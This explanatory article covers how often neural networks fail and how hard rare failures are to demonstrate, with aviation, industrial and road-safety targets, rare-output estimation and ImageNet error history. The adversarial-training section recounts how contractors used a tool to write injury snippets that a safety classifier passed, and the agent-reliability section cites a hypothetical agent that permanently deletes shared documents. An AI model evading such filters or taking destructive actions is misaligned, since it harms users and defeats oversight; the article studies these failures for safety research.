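# How often neural networks fail on high-stakes tasks: measured error rates and their distance from safety targets

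## Error rates, nines and the safety targets they are compared with

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples, such as photographs, recordings or text. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the network until its outputs come close to the wanted ones. Hospitals use such programs to read mammograms, police forces use them to search for faces, and taxi companies use them to drive cars. Nobody writes the rules that a trained network follows, so nobody can predict exactly which inputs will make it fail. But people can measure how often it fails and compare that rate with the safety targets that older industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, set for machines that can kill.

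The basic quantity is the error rate: the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. A network that misreads 20 X-rays out of 1,000 has an error rate of 2% per image. For very small rates engineers prefer to count "nines". A success rate of 99% is two nines, 99.9% is three, and in general

nines = −log₁₀(error rate).

The formula also gives fractional values, so a success rate of 95% is 1.3 nines, and halving any error rate adds 0.3. The scale is useful because success rates of 99.9% and 99.999% look almost alike as percentages, yet the first means a hundred times as many failures.

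| Success rate | Error rate | Nines | One failure in | Chance of 100 successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10⁻¹ | 1 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 10⁻² | 2 | 100 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 10⁻³ | 3 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 10⁻⁴ | 4 | 10,000 | 99% |
| 99.999% | 10⁻⁵ | 5 | 100,000 | 99.9% |
| 99.9999% | 10⁻⁶ | 6 | 1 million | 99.99% |
| 99.99999% | 10⁻⁷ | 7 | 10 million | 99.999% |
| 99.999999% | 10⁻⁸ | 8 | 100 million | 99.9999% |
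| 99.9999999% | 10⁻⁹ | 9 | 1 billion | 99.99999% |

The last column matters for any task with many steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one failure ruins the task, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without a failure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To finish 100 steps 99% of the time, a program can make only about one error per 10,000 steps.

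This calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that mistakes are never corrected, and either assumption can be wrong. A program that corrects its own mistakes will succeed more often than pⁿ. So will a program whose failures cluster in a few jobs. For example, if a program fails at every step of one job in a hundred and never fails on the rest, its error rate per step is still 1%, but it finishes 99 jobs in 100 without error.

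### Misses and false alarms

Many of these systems give a yes-or-no answer, which can be wrong in two ways. A false negative is a miss, such as a tumour the program doesn't detect. A false positive is a false alarm, such as a healthy patient it flags as ill. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a test finds, and specificity is the share of negative cases that it correctly clears.

The network usually produces a score, and a person chooses the threshold above which the score counts as a "yes". In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 scans show cancer. With the threshold at 50, the network finds 80 of the cancers and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 healthy patients, so its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 95%. If the hospital lowers the threshold to 30, the same network finds 95 cancers but wrongly flags 1,980 healthy patients, so its sensitivity rises to 95% and its specificity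 falls to 80%.

The overall error rate is a poor guide here. It is 5.2% at the first threshold and 19.9% at the second, although the second misses only 5 cancers and the first misses 20. A program that never flagged anybody would have a lower error rate than either. It would miss all 100 cancers in 10,000 scans and still be right 99% of the time, which is two nines. When real cases are rare, a single accuracy figure is therefore of little use, and readers need both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

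The same trade-off arises with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files or making purchases. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, discuss monitors that interrupt an agent when it seems about to do harm. A more sensitive monitor lets fewer harmful actions through but raises more false alarms, which erode users' trust. They suggest that the right threshold may depend on how critical the task is and whether the action can be undone.

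### Failures per what?

An error rate means very little without a unit. For example, three driving systems could each make "one error per thousand", but the first per thousand images, the second per thousand miles and the third per thousand hours. If a car's camera takes ten images a second, the first system makes 36 errors every hour. At an average of 30 miles per hour, the second makes one every 33 hours. The third makes one every 1,000 hours, or 30,000 miles, so the first makes errors 36,000 times as often as the third. The errors may also differ in kind. A misread image seldom leads to a crash, because the system often reads the next image correctly a tenth of a second later.

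The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that aviation accident rates can be per million flights, per million departures or per million flight hours. It prefers time as the measure because, it says, time of exposure to risk relates best to people's lives. The choice can change how airlines rank. If an airline that flies one-hour trips and an airline that flies ten-hour trips have the same accident rate per flight, the first has ten times the accident rate per hour.

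For AI agents, even the denominator of the error rate is uncertain. Rabanser and colleagues explain that classical engineering defines reliability as the probability of working without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. That definition requires an agreed meaning of failure, a known mix of demands and a bounded set of conditions, and they argue that agents currently have none of these. For instance, an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, and users can ask it for almost anything. An agent's error rate therefore applies only to the set of tasks on which it was measured.

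### What safety engineers ask for

The safety targets for airliners come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance to manufacturers on how to show that an aircraft's systems are safe. The FAA sets lower probability limits for failures with worse consequences. A "major" failure, for example one that significantly raises the crew's workload, may have an average probability of at most about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The limit is about 10⁻⁷ for a "hazardous" failure, which could seriously injure or kill a small number of people. It is about 10⁻⁹, or one per billion flight hours, for a "catastrophic" failure, which would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft.

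That last figure is the allowance for a single type of catastrophic failure, although people often quote it as the permitted crash rate of an aeroplane. The FAA traces it to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that hazards in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that all such failures together should stay below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that there were no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, which is 10⁻⁹ per hour, or nine nines. The FAA also warns that its figures are not goals for accident rates.

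Nor is the number enough by itself. The FAA's rules do not let a single failure lead to a catastrophe, so designers get down to 10⁻⁹ by making sure that several things must fail at once. In one of the circular's worked examples, a fault with probability 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ has to coincide with a hidden fault of probability 4 × 10⁻³, and the product is 10⁻⁹. The design still fails, because a separate rule caps hidden faults at one in a thousand. Multiplying in this way also requires independent faults, which is why the FAA asks manufacturers to look for common causes. This is awkward for neural networks: two identical copies will misread the same image in the same way, so the second copy adds almost no protection. (How many trials it would take to demonstrate such a rate directly is a separate problem, and the next one.)

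Outside aviation, the usual safety standard for comparison is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission publishes for the electronics that keep chemical plants, machinery and railways safe. The IEC's overview of the standard (IEC, 2022) describes four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. A SIL applies to a single safety function, such as "this valve opens within two seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar", and not to a whole plant.

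Each level has two numerical scales, and summaries often mix them up. An emergency valve does nothing for most of its life, so what matters is the chance that it fails when the plant needs it. A railway signalling system works all the time, so what matters is how many dangerous failures it has per hour. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, makes the same division, and the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs puts the border at one demand a year. Another manufacturer, PR electronics, sets the two scales side by side:

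| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the number of hours in a year (8,760). If a function meets one demand a year, which is the border between the columns, a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand is roughly 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, so the two scales agree there.

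These numbers are easy to misread without their unit. Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 requirement as a dangerous failure probability below 10⁻⁵, with no unit. Measured per demand, 10⁻⁵ is the lower limit of the SIL 4 range, and the requirement is only to stay below 10⁻⁴. Measured per hour, a rate just under 10⁻⁵ meets only SIL 1, the weakest level. IEC's own overview also contains an error. Its example is a hazard that would kill one person about every 10 years, with a safety function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80, to one death in about 800 years. The function's failure probability is therefore 1 in 80, which is in the SIL 1 range, but a caption on the same slide labels it SIL 2.

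These levels are also difficult to apply to neural networks. Engineers can calculate how often parts wear out, but many dangerous failures come from mistakes in the specification or the software. IEC cites a study of 34 control-system incidents in which more than 60% of the failures were already present before the system entered service. Lundteigen (2026) points out in *Functional Safety* that such faults cannot always be included in a reliability calculation. The standard handles them mostly through rules about how people design and check the system. An image classifier's mistakes are much more like these faults than like a worn valve, because the same image will produce the same wrong answer until somebody retrains the network.

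The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a goal of less than one core-damage event per 10,000 reactor-years, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour of operation. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency has asked for one per 100,000 reactor-years from new plants. Core damage means that the fuel overheats badly, though containment may still keep the radioactive material inside.

The benchmark for road safety is the existing death rate, rather than a set target as in the other fields. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated about 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2024, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is nearly 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The figure includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a system that matches it may still be less safe than a good driver. Medical device regulators set no single number, but weigh each product's errors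 against its benefits and intended use. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan propose three to five nines for AI agents that work unsupervised on high-stakes tasks.

### When the average is not enough

Two systems with the same error rate can do very different amounts of harm. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two agents that manage an organisation's files, each of which completes 80% of its tasks. One sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted shared documents. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a respectable average.

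Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), defines low stakes more exactly in *low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Only average behaviour over long periods matters in such situations, because people can gather new data and retrain the system before anything irreversible happens. He calls the rest of the alignment problem "handling catastrophes". The blogger awestover, in *low vs high stakes alignment*, calls it "high stakes" and puts the delay before retraining at about one to three months.

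Christiano also gives the idea a mathematical form. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, k the delay before the system can learn from it, and T the number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as intended, within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T.

Low stakes are forgiving because the permitted loss grows only with the square root of the number of decisions. With a hundred times as many decisions, the permitted loss grows tenfold, so the loss per decision falls to a tenth. This has been proven only for simpler kinds of learning problem, and for neural networks Christiano relies on a plausibility argument. The bound is also useful only if ρk is small next to the total value at stake. If a single decision can lose all of that value, the bound is larger than the most that could be lost.

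A photo app that mislabels one holiday picture in a hundred does little harm, so its average error rate is a fair measure of it. For a driverless car, the important number is the rate of the worst failures, because retraining after a fatal crash cannot undo the death, even if it may improve later driving. That rate can be many powers of ten below the ordinary error rate.

A situation that is low-stakes in this sense can still go badly wrong. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could do great damage there if humans could not understand the pieces, because each decision would look harmless and nobody would see a reason to retrain.

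## How many trials it takes to show that failures are rare

A network that never fails during a test has a measured error rate of zero, but its true error rate may be higher, because a short test can easily miss rare failures. The test only puts an upper limit on the true rate. When there are no failures, that limit depends solely on the number of trials.

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean test becomes. To find the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time, set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and take natural logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

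p ≈ 3/n.

If a network completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The 95% means that if the true error rate is above 3/n, n trials will produce at least one failure at least 95% of the time.

A benchmark of 500 questions can therefore show an error rate of 0.6% at best, or 2.2 nines, even if the network answers every question correctly. Failures raise the bound to about 4.7/n for one, 6.3/n for two and 7.8/n for three, so a single wrong answer in 500 moves it to 0.95%. Each extra nine takes ten times as many trials:

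| Target | Failure-free trials needed | Time at one trial a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 nines | 300 | 5 hours |
| 3 nines | 3,000 | 2 days |
| 4 nines | 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| 5 nines | 300,000 | 7 months |
| 6 nines | 3 million | 5.7 years |
| 9 nines | 3 billion | 5,700 years |

Showing that a system meets the airliner target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for a single machine. A thousand identical machines running side by side would need 342 years. A system that exactly met the target would still have a 95% chance of failing at least once in 3 billion hours, and so of failing the test. Even a system ten times better would fail the test about a quarter of the time.

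### Road deaths

Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a driverless fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the US research institute RAND, puts the figure at 275 million miles because it uses a slightly lower death rate. Paddock told the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, in *New Testing Methods Urged for Self-Driving Cars*, that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. Human drivers cause 0.12 deaths on average over that distance, so they would also complete it without a death 89% of the time.

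It takes far more driving to show that driverless cars are better than people by a given amount. Let h be the human death rate per mile, N the number of miles, and A the fraction by which the driverless cars' death rate is lower. Human drivers would cause about hN deaths, and driverless cars would cause A × hN fewer. But chance alone shifts a count by roughly its square root, so the difference must be clearly larger than √(hN). The miles needed therefore grow roughly with 1/A², and halving the improvement roughly quadruples them. The table gives the distance for a test that has an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement and a 5% chance of reporting one when the two rates are equal.

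| True reduction in deaths | Deaths human drivers would cause over the distance | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 1.7 billion |
| 20% | 144 | 12 billion |
| 10% | 600 | 50 billion |
| 5% | 2,400 | 200 billion |

These figures assume that the human rate is exact. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need 24 years to show a 20% improvement. Kalra and Paddock estimate that demonstrating safety would take from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, and they conclude that test-driving is not a practical way to do it. They call instead for new testing methods and for rules that adapt as the technology develops.

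On a mailing list, the software safety engineer Peter Bishop suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and air bags will still protect people whoever is driving (Bishop, 2016, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*). Crashes are so much more common than deaths that, on his reading of RAND's graph, 1 million miles would be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016) replied in the same thread that the cars must encounter the same range of conditions as the human drivers, and just as often.

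Bishop's proposal makes the test feasible, but it measures crashes rather than deaths. A driverless car might avoid most low-speed bumps and still have rare high-speed crashes of a kind that people seldom have. Its crash rate could then be much lower than human drivers' while its death rate was no lower.

### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, argued that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of software on which lives depend. They called the amount of testing required exorbitant, and examined and rejected two ways of reducing it.

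In a reliability growth model, engineers record the time between failures while they fix faults, fit a curve to the lengthening gaps and extrapolate it. Butler and Finelli find that these models still need excessive amounts of testing. As the software improves, each new data point takes longer to arrive, and near the target a single gap between failures would last about a billion hours.

Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Each version alone would need only 300,000 failure-free hours of testing. But this calculation depends on independence, and *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* concludes that experiments cannot justify that assumption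 at such low failure rates. If the versions share a weakness that makes both fail once in 100 million hours, the true rate is a hundred times the calculated one, and engineers would have to test for hundreds of millions of hours to notice. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that subjective arguments for independence are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

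Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, reliability researchers in London, also wrote about these limits in 1993. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites their work alongside IEC 61508. That standard highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, its strictest level, even though it also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the reliability levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

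A short calculation in Bayesian statistics, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief and updates them as evidence arrives, shows how modest. Suppose an assessor starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another T hours is

t / (t + T).

A record of 10,000 failure-free hours gives only a 50% chance of another 10,000. The assessor would need a record of 990,000 failure-free hours to be 99% sure that the next 10,000 will also be failure-free.

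Of course, assessors are rarely so ignorant. They know how the designers worked, what reviewers found and how similar products have behaved. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method that reliability researchers including Littlewood and Strigini later developed, uses that knowledge but asks for very little of it. The assessor states one belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most ε", and the calculation then assumes the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement. If θ is the stated confidence and b is a less demanding limit than ε, the confidence that the rate is at most b after n clean trials is at least

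θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−bn)].

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure before testing that a system fails at most once in 10,000 trials, and wants to be 95% sure that it fails at most once in 1,000. The formula gives about 830 failure-free trials, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. An assessor who starts only 50% sure needs about 3,300, so the weaker prior belief does not reduce the testing needed. Even the stronger belief still leaves a very large amount of testing for the airliner target. Starting 90% sure that the failure rate is at most a tenth of the target cuts the requirement from 3 billion hours to about 830 million.

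The method helps more if the assessor has some reason to believe that the system has no dangerous faults. If the assessor is 90% confident of that, a clean record gives at least a 97% chance that the system will run for the same length of time again without a dangerous failure, instead of 50%. This supports a cautious release that starts with a small fleet for a year and then moves to a larger one, with each clean period justifying the next. The method works for simple software that engineers can check completely. It is much harder to use for neural networks, because nearly every large network is known to get some inputs wrong, and the 90% confidence would have to come from something other than the test record.

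### What a clean record leaves out

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, the software stays the same and the test conditions match real use. Each assumption often fails for neural networks, which usually makes the system look safer than it is.

A 500-question benchmark might consist of 50 questions, each worded in ten slightly different ways. If a network always gets all ten versions right or all ten wrong, the test contains only 50 independent trials, and a perfect score puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 6% instead of 0.6%. Similarly, a car's daily drives on the same streets are not fully independent trials.

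Software updates make it just as hard to collect enough miles. If the fleet of 10,000 cars above receives new software every two months, each version drives only about 83 million miles, a third of what the rule of three requires for deaths. The company can add the miles driven by earlier versions only if it has reason to think that the updates did not make the cars less safe. Engineers can sometimes show that a change to ordinary software affects only one function, but retraining a neural network can change its output on almost any input.

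Test results also depend on the test conditions. Suppose a driving system never fails on dry roads but causes a death every 100,000 miles in snow. No amount of testing in Phoenix would reveal this. In a country where 2% of driving takes place in snow, the system would kill someone every 5 million miles, about 17 times the human rate. Chatbots are harder still to test because some users try to make them fail, so the mix of inputs depends on which ways of doing so people have already discovered.

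### Estimating failures rarer than the sample

A tester who can look inside a network or choose its inputs can use more than a count of failures to estimate how rare they are. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024), of the Alignment Research Center, tested whether methods that use this access can estimate rates too low to measure by ordinary sampling.

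They chose tiny language models, with one, two or four layers, so that they could measure the true rate of each output by brute force. They fed each model about 4.3 billion random samples of text from each of eight sources, such as English words or fragments of Python code, and recorded how often it predicted each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). They picked tokens with true rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and gave each estimation method a budget of roughly 65,000 runs. With that budget, plain sampling nearly always returns zero, and the rule of three shows only that the rate is probably below 5 × 10⁻⁵.

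Importance sampling makes a rare event more common in testing, then corrects the estimate for the difference. In a hypothetical example, a model fails only when its prompt contains a word that appears once in a million prompts. The tester puts the word in half of 1,000 prompts and sees 100 failures. Prompts with the word were 500,000 times as common in the test as in normal use, so each failure counts as 1/500,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 100 × 1/500,000 ÷ 1,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁷. In general, if p(x) is the normal probability of an input and q(x) is its probability in the test, each failure gets the weight p(x)/q(x). The tester has to find the word first, and the estimate would omit failures caused by a second word that the search missed.

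Activation extrapolation uses ordinary inputs, so the tester does not have to search for ones that produce the rare output. The tester records the numbers inside the network, called activations, and estimates how often they would reach values that produce that output. Wu and Hilton's main version splits each set of activations into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, producing about 4 billion artificial samples from 65,000 real ones. This works only if the two parts vary independently. They evidently did not in the experiment, because using many more samples improved the method only up to a point.

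Importance sampling did better. In the four-layer model, its best version was typically off by a factor of about 5, compared with about 9 for activation extrapolation and about 14 for a single constant guess for all tokens. (These factors are converted from the average squared errors that Wu and Hilton report on a logarithmic scale.) All the methods look better here than they would in an audit of a real system, because the researchers adjusted the raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates of other tokens, which an auditor would not have.

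Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because some failures are practically impossible to find by searching. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random. Finding an input that gives one particular output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. A model's secret trigger might be just as hard to find.

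*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), a follow-up on the same models, removes the adjustment and finds larger faults. Importance sampling often estimates the probability of the rarest tokens as exactly zero, which is the most dangerous mistake in a safety test. Extrapolation avoids zeros but overestimates the probabilities, most of all for the rarest events.

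Their alternative breaks a very rare event into a chain of fairly common steps. For example, nine steps that each have a probability of one in ten give a probability of 10⁻⁹. The program starts with many sets of activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the target token, makes slightly altered copies of them and repeats. The estimate is the product of the shares that survive each round. This method did better than extrapolation in all three models on a measure that treats over- and underestimates alike. But its errors varied more from token to token, and extrapolation did better when the researchers penalised underestimates heavily. An estimate that is reliably too high may be more useful to an auditor looking for catastrophes.

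All of this concerns single tokens in models far smaller than any commercial chatbot, whereas a harmful answer is a long text that can take countless forms. Parulekar and Liu describe work by Angell and colleagues (2026) that comes closer to measuring the risk of such answers. For a fixed prompt, Angell's team alters a model's activations to make harmful answers common, samples from the altered model, and reweights the results to estimate how often the original model would produce them. This takes far fewer samples than testing the original model directly, but it estimates the risk for only one prompt, not for everything users might type.

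### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

Developers test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries and then release it to answer billions from users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, aims to forecast the failures of a large deployment from a small test in which none had yet appeared.

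A chatbot can answer the same query safely today and harmfully tomorrow. Researchers in one study therefore measured each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces the bad behaviour, which is much more informative than a pass or a fail. They found that small risks add up across a large deployment, so at least one harmful answer could be likely even when no single query was likely to produce one.

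The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Let p be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. The researchers transform it into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and assume that for large n the score lies on a straight line:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries succeeds once in 10⁸ attempts and the most dangerous of 1,000 once in 10⁶. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, so each further tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.75. The forecast success rate of the most dangerous query is then 10⁻⁴·⁵ for 10,000 queries, about 10⁻³·⁴ for 100,000 and about 10⁻²·⁵ for a million.

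To test this, the researchers took 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a model write 100,000 queries asking how to make each one. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the queries to make each forecast, then checked it against as many as 90,000. In most of these tests they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute. The forecast for the most dangerous query was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% when they forecast 90,000 queries from 900. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

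The average error was much worse, at 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. So most of the method's forecasts are fairly close, but some are too far off to be useful, and a developer can't tell in advance which kind they have. The method did better in a smaller, more realistic test, in which the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a revealing keyword. The average error there was a factor of 1.5.

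Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three powers of ten, but going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones would require six. They expect the trend to continue but did not test this. They also drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source, so the experiment doesn't account for users who change their approach once they learn what works.

### When people search for failures

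Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in California, studied an artificial task with a clearly defined catastrophe (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*). A language model continues a story by one sentence, which must not describe anyone being injured. A second network, a classifier, scores each continuation and blocks the risky ones. The classifier had 304 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

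The team blocked any continuation that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious. This rejected roughly a quarter of harmless continuations, but the model could write a replacement, and human judges saw almost no loss of quality.

On ordinary text, the filter worked well. People found 2,447 injurious snippets in a random sample of 100,033, and each of the four classifiers compared missed two or three of them. The miss rate was about 0.1% per injurious snippet (three nines), and there were two or three misses per 100,000 snippets of any kind (about 4.6 nines). Even for a classifier with two misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 0.26% per injurious snippet. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that the test was too small to rank the classifiers.

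The team then paid contractors to write injurious snippets that the classifier would accept. A software tool showed the contractors which words most affected the score and suggested replacements. With the tool, they took 13 minutes on average to write a snippet that the basic classifier accepted. After the team added the successful attacks to the training data, a technique called adversarial training, the average rose to 26 minutes. Without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44. The miss rate on ordinary text did not change.

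These times may include snippets that would not have passed the final filter, because the training rounds counted a snippet as a success once its score fell below 5%, a much looser limit than the filter's 0.2%. But the paper's lead author, dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, reports an example that did pass. A colleague used the tool to write a peaceful garden scene followed by a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%. Finding the example took about 40 minutes. Someone reading random snippets at two a minute would need around 300 to 400 hours to find a single miss, which would probably be less blatant.

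Random testing measures how often failures occur when nobody is looking for them, while the contractors' times measure how hard failures are to find. A network can do very well on the first measure and badly on the second. The 4.6 nines are the relevant figure if every user is just writing stories, but that level of reliability offers very little protection if even one user is determined to get past the filter.

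dmz says that the team fell well short of its aim, a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, and that its first blog post about the project was too positive. He suspects that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style. Most of their examples were borderline cases, so the training included few blatant injuries of the kind that his colleague later slipped past it.

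In a comment on the post, Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3, a much larger model, detected the exploding eyes when he asked it to go through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood, who had written the example, was not surprised, because he had built it to fool a different network. He wanted to know how long someone attacking GPT-3 with the same tools would take to fool it.

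## Error on public image and language benchmarks since 2010

The longest public record of neural networks' error rates comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with reference answers. Researchers test new systems on the same items, so the scores show how quickly errors have fallen. The record for a benchmark usually ends before accuracy reaches 99%, because researchers move on to a harder test.

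### ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that online workers sorted into over 20,000 categories. Its best-known use was a yearly competition that began in 2010, with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. The main measure was top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the correct category was not among a program's five guesses. Each photograph has one official label but may show several objects, so five guesses are fairer than one. Top-1 error allows only one guess and is therefore higher.

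The winners' error rates up to 2014 come from the organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), and the later ones come from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | 0.55 |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | 0.59 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 0.79 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 0.93 |
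| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 1.17 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 1.45 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 1.65 |

AlexNet was the first large neural network to win the ImageNet contest, and it cut the error by more than a third. Between 2010 and 2017 the error fell by a factor of 12.5, or 1.1 nines, and halved about every 23 months. The organisers changed some of the categories before 2012, so the first two rows are only roughly comparable with the rest. They ended the classification contest after 2017. SENet is still first in the top-5 table on the *ImageNet* page of Codesota, a leaderboard site.

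Top-1 error has fallen much more slowly. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) measured it at 43.5% for AlexNet and 17.1% for the best model of 2018. Noisy Student had reached 11.6% by November 2019, according to OpenCodePapers' *Image Classification on ImageNet*. In May 2026 the lowest figure on Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* was 9.0%, for CoCa, a Google model from 2022. Accuracy therefore gained 0.7 nines in ten years, with error halving roughly every four years.

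Some of the remaining "errors" are correct answers that the official label does not allow. Peychev, Müller and colleagues report in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* that the best models exceed 95% accuracy under newer label sets and scoring rules. Chatbots that accept images can also classify them, but published comparisons conflict. Kisel (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, traces the conflict to test procedures that inflate or underestimate the chatbots' accuracy.

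### The human score on ImageNet

The common claim that neural networks passed human accuracy on ImageNet in 2015 is based on one person's top-5 error of 5.1%.

To measure human error, the organisers of the ImageNet challenge built a web page that showed a photograph beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each. Untrained people did badly because they didn't know which categories existed, so the organisers relied on two annotators who practised first. One practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images and got 5.1% wrong. GoogLeNet got 6.8% wrong on the same 1,500 images. The other annotator practised on 100 images, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong.

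With 1,500 images, sampling error alone means the first annotator's true error rate could be between about 4.0% and 6.2%. The second annotator's result suggests that differences between people, or in how long they practise, affect the measured rate more than sampling error does.

About 37% of the first annotator's mistakes were confusions between similar kinds of animal, such as the more than 120 breeds of dog in the data set. Another 24% came from not realising that the right category was on the list. The 5.1% therefore partly measures how well one person had memorised the list. Of the 204 images that both annotators labelled, both were wrong on 2.4%, but a pair working together would achieve that error rate only if they chose the right answer whenever one of them had it.

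*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) was, to its authors' knowledge, the first publication to report an ImageNet error below the 5.1% measured for a human. The paper cautioned that this does not show that machines recognise objects better than people in general. Later that year, ResNet's 3.57% was the first winning score clearly below the human's error rate, even allowing for sampling error in the human figure.

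### Two nines on small pictures

Networks have passed two nines on easier image benchmarks. In 2012, Dan Cireșan and colleagues reported an error of 0.23% on MNIST, a set of scanned handwritten digits. That is 23 mistakes on 10,000 test images, or 2.6 nines.

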